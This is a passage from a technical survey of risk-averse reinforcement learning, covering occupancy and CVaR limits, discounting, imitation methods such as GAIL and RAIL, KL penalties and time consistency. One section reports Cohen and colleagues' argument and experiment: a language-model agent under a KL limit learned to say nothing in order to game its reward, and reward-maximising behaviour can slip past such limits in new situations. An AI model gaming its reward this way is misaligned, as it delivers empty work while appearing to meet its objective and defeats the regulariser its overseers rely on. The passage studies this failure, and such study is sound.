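where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and σ limits how steep the penalty can be. The dependence on the number of states and actions is the same as for a risk-neutral agent, so caution adds little cost as long as cσ is small.

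The log barrier does not meet this condition, because its slope has no upper limit near τ. Chehade and colleagues have the same problem with their own guarantees, so they require the occupancies to stay a fixed distance from τ. The barrier can also be undefined from the start, because the algorithm begins by assuming that the agent spends equal time everywhere. If hazards cover ten of a hundred cells, that assumption puts 0.1 of the agent's time in hazards, which already exceeds a limit of 0.05. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, and Zhang and colleagues leave extending the method from tables to neural networks for future work.

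The experiments used a ten-by-ten grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. In one maze, two paths led to the goal, and some areas had negative rewards. The risk-neutral agent went through these areas, while the agent with a variance penalty avoided them. Over 100 simulated episodes, their average returns were similar, but the variance was lower with the penalty. A second experiment penalised divergence from an earlier policy. No experiment tested the log barrier or peak exposure, the two penalties that refer directly to dangerous places. In the maze, the dangerous areas were also the ones with uneven rewards, so the result mainly supports penalising per-step variance in a setting that favours it.

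### Risk measures over the agent's time

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply risk measures such as CVaR to the reward of single steps, weighted by the occupancy. They build on a 2023 method by Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli, which had no constraints. Ordinary CVaR averages the worst α share of episodes, whereas this version averages the worst α share of the agent's time. The threshold formula for CVaR still applies, with steps in place of episodes:

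[1 / (1 − γ)] × max over b of { b − (1/α) Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) (b − r(s, a))⁺ }

As before, fixing b leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning task, here with modified rewards. Lee and colleagues add an outer loop to a standard algorithm to adjust the thresholds and the penalty weight on each constraint.

The score is never higher than the CVaR of the whole return at the same α, and it can be far lower. Suppose each step of Route A gives a reward of 1 and a fall subtracts 40. Falls happen on 0.5% of steps. At α = 0.01, the worst steps average −19, so the score over ten steps is −190, although the worst possible return is −30. The score also depends on when rewards arrive. At α = 0.1, Route C scores 6 if the corridor gives 0.6 at every step, but 0 if the whole reward comes at the end.

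Lee and colleagues tested their method on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots that records a cost of 1 for every step on which a robot breaks a safety rule. They maximised the average return while limiting the CVaR of the safety variable. The baseline was PPO without a limit. The table shows averages over the last ten episodes.

| Navigation task | Cost, PPO | Cost, with limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, with limit |
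|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The limited agent broke no rules, but on Button it lost almost 90% of its reward. These tasks cannot show whether CVaR was responsible for the improvement, because each step either breaks the rule or doesn't. The average cost of the worst α share of steps is therefore the hazard share divided by α, as long as the hazard share is below α. At α = 0.1, capping this average at 0.5 is the same as capping the hazard share at 0.05. For yes-or-no hazards, the CVaR limit is an ordinary occupancy limit scaled by 1/α. The two limits differ for a quantity that varies by degree, such as speed, because CVaR also counts how far the agent goes over the threshold. In the speed-limit tasks, the learned threshold matched the upper quantile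 of the robot's speeds, as the theory predicts.

### A limit that holds only on average

Under the ledge limit, the best policy still takes Route A in a quarter of episodes on average. In those episodes the agent spends 0.2 of its time on the ledge, four times the limit of 0.05, and in the others it spends none.

Whether this matters depends on whether harm averages out across episodes, as with the choice of α for CVaR. Over a thousand episodes, the agent crosses the ledge about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the overall share of time it spends there stays close to 0.05. An owner who sends out a robot only once gets no such averaging.

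Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, make a related objection to caution penalties. Such penalties apply to the occupancy averaged over infinitely many episodes, whereas an agent runs only a few. If the penalty is convex, averaging the occupancy first can lower the result but never raise it. Suppose the penalty is 100 times the square of the ledge share. For the mixed policy's averaged occupancy, the penalty is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. But the penalty for a single episode is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. When occupancy is pooled over n episodes, the average penalty is 0.25 + 0.75/n, so the gap is 0.75 for one episode and less than 0.01 for a hundred.

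A policy that is optimal for the averaged occupancy may therefore be a poor choice for a few episodes. Mutti and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n)

where T is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and L measures how steeply the objective can change. They give the example of a robot that trains in a simulator and then faces a single real episode. For such a robot, the best policy may need a memory, because it should avoid the hazard once it has used up its allowance.

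Linear limits don't have this mismatch. The expected share of time on the ledge is 0.05 whether the agent runs one episode or a million, so if the designer's requirement concerns the expected share, the policy that is optimal for the average is also optimal for one episode. The first objection still applies, because the designer may have wanted a limit on each episode.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the mismatch does not disappear in endless episodes, as Mutti and colleagues had suggested it would. In Santos and colleagues' example, the first action sends the agent permanently to one of two states, so the agent sees only one of them however long the episode lasts, while the averaged occupancy covers both. For a broad class of convex penalties, they prove that the gap is at least proportional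 to the variance of the occupancy between episodes, divided by the number of episodes.

One approach is to plan for a single episode. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) extends the state with a record of where the agent has spent its time so far. The agent then plans each action by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. With enough simulations, the search finds the best action at every step. This method requires heavy computation during use and a model of the environment to simulate.

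Another approach is to limit exposure in the worst episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the CVaR of an episode's total cost, where the tail consists of the highest costs. It also describes Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an earlier algorithm that learns an estimate of this CVaR and adjusts the weight of a penalty on it. This approach can distinguish an agent that is exposed for a fifth of every episode from one that is exposed throughout one episode in five and never in the others. Both have an average share of 0.2, but in the worst tenth of episodes the share is 0.2 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

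Limiting the average share of time on the ledge to 0.05 in the worst tenth of episodes still lets the agent take Route A in 2.5% of episodes, a tenth as many as before. An ordinary limit of 0.005 would have had the same effect, because the agent spends either 0.2 of an episode on the ledge or none of it. A CVaR limit is more useful where exposure varies widely between episodes.

### Time in danger and ever entering it

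Some hazards can cause harm the first time the agent encounters them. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can be permanently damaged by exceeding its torque limit even once. They also mention cars that must keep a minimum distance and drones that must stay within a range of altitudes. A limit on time treats one long visit the same as many short ones of the same total length, even if every entry carries the same risk.

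The designer can restate the problem so that an occupancy limit covers whether the agent enters the region at all. The designer can add a marker to the state that records whether the agent has ever entered the region, and assign a penalty of 1 to the first entry. Without discounting, the average total penalty is then the probability of entering at least once. Kushwaha and colleagues describe another method, in which any violation leads to a heavily penalised failure state that the agent cannot leave. The marker can double the number of states, but the problem remains a linear programme.

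| Limit on the ledge | Episodes on Route A | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8 |
| Average share of time at most 0.05 | 25% | 7.25 |
| Probability of entering at most 0.05 | 5% | 7.05 |
| Average share in the worst tenth of episodes at most 0.05 | 2.5% | 7.025 |
| No entry | 0% | 7 |

Even a complete ban lowers the average return by only 1 here, because Route B is almost as good as A. The stricter limits would lower it much more if every alternative were poor.

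### Late exposure

Discounting can hide danger that comes late. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ in the occupancy, so at γ = 0.99 the steps from t = 300 onwards have a combined weight of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. An agent that enters the hazard region at step 300 and never leaves therefore satisfies a limit of 0.05. The first five steps together have about the same weight.

Discounting makes sense for rewards if later ones are worth less, but a machine breakdown is no less serious in the second year than on the first day. The designer can give the cost a discount factor closer to 1 than the reward's, but then reward and cost no longer share a single occupancy, and the linear programme loses its simple form. For tasks without an end, the designer can instead use the long-run average share of time, which Santos and colleagues also study. This average weights all periods equally, but a visit of limited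 length does not affect it, however dangerous the visit is.

### Naming the hazard

An occupancy limit protects only against hazards that someone has named and that the agent can recognise. It can also push the agent towards a hazard that nobody has named. Suppose Route B is closed and only the ledge has a limit. The best policy then takes A in a quarter of episodes and the corridor in the rest, for an average return of 6.5. If the corridor floods, the average drops to −8.5, although the ledge share is still 0.05. Without the limit, the agent would have stayed on the ledge and received a return of 8.

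Robust planning has a similar weakness, but naming a place to avoid is easier than specifying how its transitions might change. Site managers often know which areas are off limits but cannot give the probability of an accident. They may also learn of a hazard only after training, which is why Chehade and colleagues set the occupancy risk at deployment. If nobody has listed a danger, the designer needs other evidence of where the agent can safely go.

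## Matching the behaviour of an expert

Expert matching trains an agent to behave like a competent person in recorded demonstrations. These can show where the agent may safely go, even if nobody has listed the dangers. An experienced driver, for example, slows down on wet leaves and keeps clear of lorries without needing a written penalty for failing to. The designer doesn't have to choose a risk measure or define a hazard region and, in many versions, doesn't have to write a reward.

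The argument for this approach is that if the agent's occupancy d equals the expert's occupancy d_E, the two have the same average return under every reward function, including one that the expert cares about but has never put into words. Suppose the expert steers around an oily patch of floor because oil ruins the wheels. An agent with the same occupancy spends equally little time on the oil, even if it has no information about the damage. The guarantee weakens gradually as the occupancies diverge. If a share ε of the agent's time would have to move to make them equal, and rewards lie between −R and R, the average returns differ by at most 2εR/(1 − γ).

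### Copying single actions

The simplest form of expert matching is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Training requires no reward and no interaction with the environment.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data, because errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly different from those in the recordings, where its predictions are worse, so it makes further mistakes. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake it makes one at every remaining step. On average, it makes about half a mistake in a ten-step episode, but 37 in a hundred-step episode. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would average only one in the longer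 episode.

A good driver rarely skids, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from a skid. For risk, this gap matters more than the number of errors.

### Matching occupancies with a discriminator

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than every other policy. A second stage then trains an agent to minimise that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages together amount to matching the expert's occupancies. If the method may use any cost function, and the agent spends more time somewhere than the expert does, some cost function can penalise the excess without limit, so the agent can avoid the penalty only by matching the expert exactly.

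Exact matching is impractical because recordings are finite. In a large environment they omit most states, and an agent that matched them exactly could never visit those states, even harmless ones. Older methods, known as apprenticeship learning, avoid this by matching only the averages of a few chosen features. If the features describe speed and distance but not the ledge, an agent can match every average and still cross the ledge.

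Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces the exact match with a contest between two neural networks. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states and actions it produces.
2. Train a discriminator D(s, a), a number between 0 and 1, to estimate how likely it is that a state and action came from the agent and not from the expert.
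3. Update the policy to lower the average of log D, with a bonus for randomness in its actions.

With equal amounts of data from the agent and the expert, the best discriminator is D = d/(d + d_E), which equals 1/2 everywhere once the occupancies match. Substituting it into the training objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between d and d_E. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, restates this result. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each occupancy to their midpoint.

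GAIL scores whole paths, so an agent that strays can score better by returning to familiar states. But the agent must act in the environment or a simulator during training, including while it is still bad at the task.

### Demonstrations as a penalty

A designer who has both a reward and some demonstrations can combine them. Among the caution penalties of Zhang and colleagues is the KL divergence from a demonstrated occupancy, and with it the agent maximises

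J(π) − c KL(d ‖ d_E)

Robust planning uses the same divergence to compare transition probabilities. Here it compares how the agent and the expert spend their time.

In the three-route example, suppose an expert takes Route C in eight of ten training demonstrations and Route B in two. An agent that copies these shares averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2 in training. With the penalty, the agent can shift towards routes that have higher average returns. If the routes share no steps, the best share of each route is proportional to its demonstrated share times exp(average return / c). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula for a general KL penalty and describes it as tilting the base policy by the reward.

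| Penalty weight c | A (ledge) | B | C (corridor) | Average in training | Average with flooded corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6.2 | −9.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 6.4 | −5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65% | 35% | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 97% | 3% | 7.0 | 6.4 |

The agent never takes the ledge, because any multiple of zero is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains this in terms of belief. The demonstrated behaviour acts as a prior and the reward as evidence, and no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. The last column improves as c falls only because B happened to give more reward than C in training.

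*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a theoretical study of adversarial imitation, uses an identity for penalties on action choices that also holds here. The gap between a policy's penalised score and the best possible one equals the penalty weight times the policy's KL divergence from the best policy. At c = 1, pure copying scores 6.2 and the best mixture about 6.295, and the difference of 0.095 is the divergence between them. An agent with a nearly optimal score must therefore behave nearly like the optimal policy, which is not true without a penalty.

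The order of the two occupancies in the KL divergence determines how heavily it penalises time spent in places the expert never visited. Suppose the agent spends 20% of its time in such a place and otherwise behaves like the expert. The divergence is infinite if the agent's occupancy comes first, but only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22, if the expert's comes first.

| Measure of the gap | Penalty |
|---|---|
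| KL(d ‖ d_E), agent first | infinite |
| KL(d ‖ d_E) with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ under each demonstrated share | 6.4 |
| KL(d_E ‖ d), expert first | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon, as in GAIL | 0.07 |

If the penalty is a KL divergence with the agent's distribution first, it is infinite when the agent does anything missing from the demonstrations. With the expert's distribution first, it is infinite when the agent never does something the expert did, but it rises only a little when the agent adds behaviour of its own. Behavioural cloning in effect minimises the second kind of divergence over actions. GAIL's measure never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so a large enough reward could outweigh it.

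Zhang and colleagues use the strict order but need the floor, because their convergence proof requires a penalty with a bounded slope. The floor replaces the ban on the ledge with a very large, finite penalty. In the example, the agent returns to the ledge once c drops below about 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on the same grid as their variance penalty. A risk-neutral agent first learned in a version where one area gave a reward of −5 per step, a better area gave 0.3 and the goal gave 1. Its occupancy then served as the demonstration for a changed version, in which the bad area gave 0 and the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The agent with the penalty learned faster and spent less time in the formerly bad area than one without it. They compare this to a mouse that refuses food after the experimenter has switched off the electric shocks.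 The experiment shows that avoidance persists after an area has become harmless, but it provides no evidence about protection from new dangers. The avoidance also came from an explicit reward of −5, not from a person's unstated judgement.

### The same average with a worse tail

An imitator can match an expert's occupancy exactly and still have much lower returns in its worst episodes. Suppose a driver passes two forks, and at each one the left road gives 10 and the right road gives 0. The expert always takes the left road exactly once, at a fork chosen at random, so every episode returns 10. An imitator that ignores its earlier choices matches the occupancy by tossing a coin at each fork. Its average return is also 10, but a quarter of its episodes return 0, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0, compared with 10 for the expert.

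If the expert and the imitator both decide from the current state alone, matching occupancies exactly also matches their risk, because only one such policy has a given occupancy. But human experts also act on what they remember, and real matches are never exact. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) proves that policies whose occupancies are within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other can differ in CVaR by at least δ/α. Suppose an expert always takes Route C, and an imitator does the same except in one episode out of a hundred, when it makes a mistake and gets a return of −30. The imitator's average return is only 0.36 lower than the expert's, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.6 lower.

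Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, looked for such tails in practice. They trained GAIL on five simulated robot tasks, using 18 to 25 expert episodes for four of them and 240 for Humanoid, and measured returns with the reward used to train the expert. Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so RAIL computes this term from the discriminator's scores. It sums the scores over each episode and puts extra weight on the tenth of episodes that look least like the expert's. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.1, converted to returns.

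| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the expert on every task except Walker, and RAIL improved on GAIL on all five tasks. However, each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the worst tenth is only five episodes. On Humanoid, the value-at-risk was 2,641 for GAIL and 9,840 for the expert, so at least a tenth of GAIL's episodes were far below the expert's usual level. This suggests generally poor imitation, not just a rare failure.

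Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. They point out that these tasks are deterministic, so the policy's random actions are the only source of chance. They also report correcting an error in one of RAIL's gradient formulas before testing the method. Their main objection is that RAIL pushes the agent's worst episodes towards the expert's average behaviour and ignores how bad the expert's own worst episodes are. Santara and colleagues did this on purpose because they wanted low risk whatever the expert's preferences.

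Lacotte and colleagues instead want an agent whose CVaR is at least as good as the expert's. Converted to returns, their method trains the agent to minimise

max over f of { E[G_f(expert)] − E[G_f(agent)] + λ ( CVaR_α[G_f(expert)] − CVaR_α[G_f(agent)] ) }

where G_f is the return under a candidate reward f, which the discriminator supplies. Full training adds GAIL's randomness bonus and a term that limits the choice of f. The objective compares averages with averages and tails with tails.

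The experiments used four tasks, with randomness added before testing. In CartPole, for instance, one of the two pushes had a 20% chance of being multiplied by a whole number between 0 and 8. All methods learned from 100 expert episodes. The table shows CVaR at α = 0.3, expressed as returns, with 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
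|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

The CartPole result is better evidence of hidden tail risk than anything in *RAIL*, although it comes from that paper's critics. GAIL's average return there was 296, only 11% below the expert's 333, but its CVaR was 63% below the expert's. The risk-sensitive method clearly beat RAIL only on CartPole, where it still fell 29% short of the expert. Lacotte and colleagues report larger advantages for the ten best of the last hundred policies in each run, but they picked these policies using the true costs, which an imitator doesn't have. The CartPole and Pendulum experts were trained on a CVaR objective, so someone had already specified a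 risk measure before the imitation began.

### Inferring the expert's attitude to risk

An agent can also use demonstrations to work out which risk measure the expert applies, and then plan with that measure. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) does this for coherent measures, extending an earlier paper by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues. It relies on a theorem by Artzner and colleagues that every coherent measure equals the worst average over some set of probability distributions. Learning an expert's risk measure therefore means learning this set, and each choice the expert makes rules out some candidates.

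In the three-route example, an expert with a coherent risk measure who prefers C to A must treat the 5% risk of a fall as if it were at least 10%, the probability at which C's average equals A's. To prefer C to B, the expert must treat B's bad outcome as having a probability of at least 60%.

The set of distributions can also represent dislike of unknown odds. In the Ellsberg paradox, people can win $10 by drawing a ball of the right colour from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour wins, and no single estimate of the unknown mixture explains both choices. If a person thinks the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60% red and plans for the worst case, they value a bet on either colour at $4 with that urn and $5 with the known one.

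Singh and colleagues find the set by linear programming when the expert makes single decisions. For longer tasks, they look for the risk measure and costs that make the observed choices most probable. They tested the method on ten people playing a driving game, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Using one minute of driving per person, the method reproduced styles ranging from very cautious to risk-neutral. It predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. A short sample can therefore reveal some of the differences between people, though these ten players risked nothing in the simulator and may drive differently on a road.

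*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assumes a model of the expert and adjusts its parameters by gradient steps. Singh and colleagues object that such a model fixes the form of the risk measure in advance, and that each step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

An inferred risk measure can apply to situations the expert never faced, which copied behaviour cannot. But the expert's choices in training may not pin down the measure precisely enough to predict what the expert would do after the environment changes. If the expert judges routes by CVaR, taking C shows only that α is at most 0.5. Once the corridor has flooded and C is no longer an option, an expert with α between 0.25 and 0.5 would take the ledge (A), and one with α below 0.25 would take B. A designer could find out which range applies by asking the expert to choose between A and B. *Eliciting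 Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) develops this approach. The answer would still not explain the two demonstrations of B, because an expert guided by CVaR alone never takes B while C is available.

### When the environment or the body differs

The crumbled ledge doesn't affect the imitator, because the expert never went there. The flood reduces the imitator's average from 6.2 to −9.8, because the expert's favourite route is now the worst one. Demonstrations record what the expert did, but not the conditions that made it sensible. The expert may check the corridor for water before every trip, but in ten dry episodes it would take the same route whether or not it checked.

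Actions the expert didn't take are just as hard to interpret. The expert may have avoided a ledge because it is dangerous, because they fear heights, or because nobody had mentioned it. A strict KL penalty would keep the agent off the ledge in all three cases, even after someone fitted a railing.

The learner may also lack the expert's skill. Suppose a mountaineer falls from the ledge in 1% of crossings and so averages 9.6 on Route A. A clumsier robot that copies the route but falls in 20% of crossings averages 2, and would have done better in the corridor. Both spend 0.2 of their time on the ledge, so comparing occupancies does not reveal the difference unless the state records falls.

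New demonstrations recorded after the flood would solve the problem, because an expert who sees the water takes B. But the designer has to notice the change and discard the old recordings. If ten new demonstrations of B are added to the ten old ones, the imitator still takes C 40% of the time and averages −1.4.

Matching the expert's states without its actions helps when the environment changes what actions do. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches how often the expert moves from one state to another, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) also learns from state trajectories. Zhang and colleagues describe a state-only version of their penalty. If an engine loses power, the expert's recorded throttle settings no longer produce the expert's path, but a state-matching agent can find settings that do. State matching doesn't help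 if the path itself has become dangerous. A strict KL penalty would help in that case only if the state includes the water and the agent replans at deployment. The flooded corridor would then count as a state the expert never visited, leaving B as the only option.

### A reward-maximising agent tied to an imitation

The penalties described so far assume that the designer knows the expert's behaviour exactly, but in practice the reference is usually a model that predicts the expert. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can make the penalty ineffective. The paper focuses mainly on language models, which developers train to maximise a reward while penalising divergence from a model that predicts human text.

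A careful predictor must give some probability to behaviour it has not seen. Suppose it adds one imaginary demonstration of each route to the ten real ones, so that the ledge gets a probability of 1/13, or about 8%. An agent with a KL penalty towards this predictor takes the ledge in 30% of episodes at c = 1 and in 64% at c = 0.5, although the expert never took it. The agent's divergence from the expert is therefore infinite, even though the agent is close to the predictor and the predictor is close to the expert. The identity in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* does not prevent this, because the best penalised policy now crosses the ledge.

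More data solves the problem in familiar situations. With a thousand demonstrations in the same proportions, the agent takes the ledge in only about 2% of episodes at c = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that more data doesn't help in the same way in new situations. Their ideal predictor considers every computer program that might describe the expert, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any such program has a slightly longer version that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then starts to maximise the agent's reward. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change this ratio. After the event, following the reward-maximising behaviour adds only about 14 (20 × log 2) to the agent's KL divergence in total, however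 long it continues.

The argument requires the event, the reward and the target score to be simple to describe. Simple events that have never happened before do not run out quickly, and Cohen and colleagues cite the unprecedented road conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation instead makes the problem worse, because the agent then raises the probability only of actions that maximise its reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the expert.

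Nobody can run the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL allowance of 20 for each conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the allowance, and later ones added little divergence. With an allowance of 10, the agent was also often silent. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real teaching conversations look like this. An automated judge preferred the original model to the agent in 85% of comparisons at the lower allowance and 89% at the higher one. The experiment shows that a limit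 that looks tight can permit behaviour unlike that of the people in the data. However, silence is a harmless failure, and the theorem also requires maximising reward to be a simple behaviour, which the experiment does not show.

They propose an imitator that can ask the expert for help. It keeps every plausible model of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. Suppose one model predicts left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.1, and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the expert.

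An older method, DAgger (2011), also asks the expert for help. It corrects compounding errors by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches during training. The cautious imitator also asks during use, so it can get help if it first encounters a flooded corridor then, provided it can perceive the water. Its requests become rare over time, since the sum over all steps of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. But Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute the imitator's policy. They suggest approximating the plausible models with an ensemble of networks, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

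## Which risk objectives can be optimised over many steps

A designer who has chosen an objective still needs an algorithm that finds the best policy under it. In the three-route example, the agent chooses only once, so the designer can score all three policies. With two actions at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion sequences of actions. For the average return, the designer can use the Bellman equation to solve one small problem per state instead of checking every sequence. Most of the risk measures in this comparison have no such equation unless the agent has extra memory.

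### Why the average splits into steps

If r is the next reward, s′ the next state and G′ the return from there on, then

E[G] = E[r + γE[G′ | s′]]

A planner needs only one number from each later state, its average return, to compute the average return at an earlier state. The best choice at a later state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the planner can work backwards from the end of the episode, which is called dynamic programming.

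CVaR, like variance, does not follow this pattern. Suppose the agent receives 100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with equal chances of 20 and −8. The table shows the CVaR of each plan at α = 0.5.

| Choice after heads | Judged at the start | Judged afresh after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble on 20 or −8 | 6 | −8 |

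At the start, the worst half of episodes are those with heads, and they average (20 − 8)/2 = 6 if the agent gambles. After heads, the worst half of the remaining possibilities is the −8, so a planner working backwards would choose the certain 0 and miss the better plan. One number per state is also too little information, because a certain −8 after heads has the same CVaR there as the gamble but would lower the score at the start from 6 to −8.

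Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, define time consistency as the requirement that a policy optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision. CVaR violates this requirement in the coin example.

One can see this as a defect of the measure. An agent that reconsiders after heads will refuse the gamble, so the plan's actual value is 0 rather than 6. The plan to gamble after heads also depends on a prize of 100 that the agent can no longer win by then, although two agents with the same options and the same α should arguably choose alike.

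The opposite reading is that the agent should keep to its plan. The designer asked for a good average over the worst half of whole episodes, and after heads the agent is already in that half. Applying α = 0.5 again would count the same bad luck twice, so on this reading the agent should now maximise its plain average, which favours the gamble.

The choice between these readings depends on who judges the agent and when. A fund manager who answers to clients every day may be unable to defend a gamble by citing a plan made last January. But if a policy runs unchanged after training and its owner looks only at complete episodes, nobody reconsiders the plan partway through, and following it gives the owner what they asked for. The remaining difficulty is computational, because the policy needs enough memory to carry out the plan.

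### Mean and variance

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, studied whether any policy for a task of fixed length can achieve a given average return while keeping the variance of the return below a given limit. Such a policy may need to choose some actions at random. Suppose one action always returns 0, another has a mean and a variance of 1, and the limit on the variance is 0.5. A deterministic agent has to take the first action and gets 0, but an agent that takes the second with probability 0.29 averages 0.29 and stays within the limit.

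The policy may also need memory. In another of their examples, the agent can stop at once with 0 or play on. If it plays, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then decides whether to take a further 1. An agent that remembers its first reward can meet a variance limit of zero by taking the further 1 only after a 0, so its total is always 1. An agent that sees only its current state can't cancel the variation and has to stop at once with 0. The agent with memory succeeds by turning down a guaranteed reward when its first reward was 1, which is the perverse behaviour that variance penalties also encourage.

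If the agent may randomise, the state, the time and the reward so far are all it needs to remember. But finding the policy is still hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a puzzle, which is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They turn the puzzle into a task as follows:

1. Half of all episodes end immediately with a return of 0.
2. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and either gains or loses each number.
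3. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly.

With the list 3, 5, 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, for a total of zero. Any algorithm that finds zero-variance policies therefore also solves the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large. If rewards are small whole numbers, there are few possible totals, and a planner can tabulate them all. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that do this, with running time that grows with the size of the rewards, but the agent must track its total reward. They prove that the problem stays NP-hard for an agent that sees only the state and the time, even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. Their proof uses a task in which the agent must cancel an earlier reward of 1 or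 −1 without remembering which it received. An agent that tracked its total would know which sign to choose.

Replacing the limit with a penalty removes the need for randomness, but the problem is still hard. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (2022) considers tasks with non-negative rewards that continue until the agent reaches a goal. Deciding whether the penalised score can reach a given value is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the task. For tasks without loops, the problem is PSPACE-hard, a weaker result that still implies NP-hardness.

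These results concern the worst case, and many real tasks may be easier. They explain why practical methods find only policies that small changes cannot improve, or replace the variance of the return with the variance of single rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the field still lacked an efficient approach for total rewards over a fixed number of steps, although portfolio selection and inventory management often take this form.

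### Tracking the reward so far

When b is fixed in the threshold formula for CVaR, b − (1/α)E[(b − G)⁺], the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall, E[(b − G)⁺]. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott showed that ordinary backward planning can do this if the state includes the gap, the part of b that the agent has yet to earn. After a reward r, a gap of x becomes (x − r)/γ. Dividing by γ compensates for the lower weight of later rewards.

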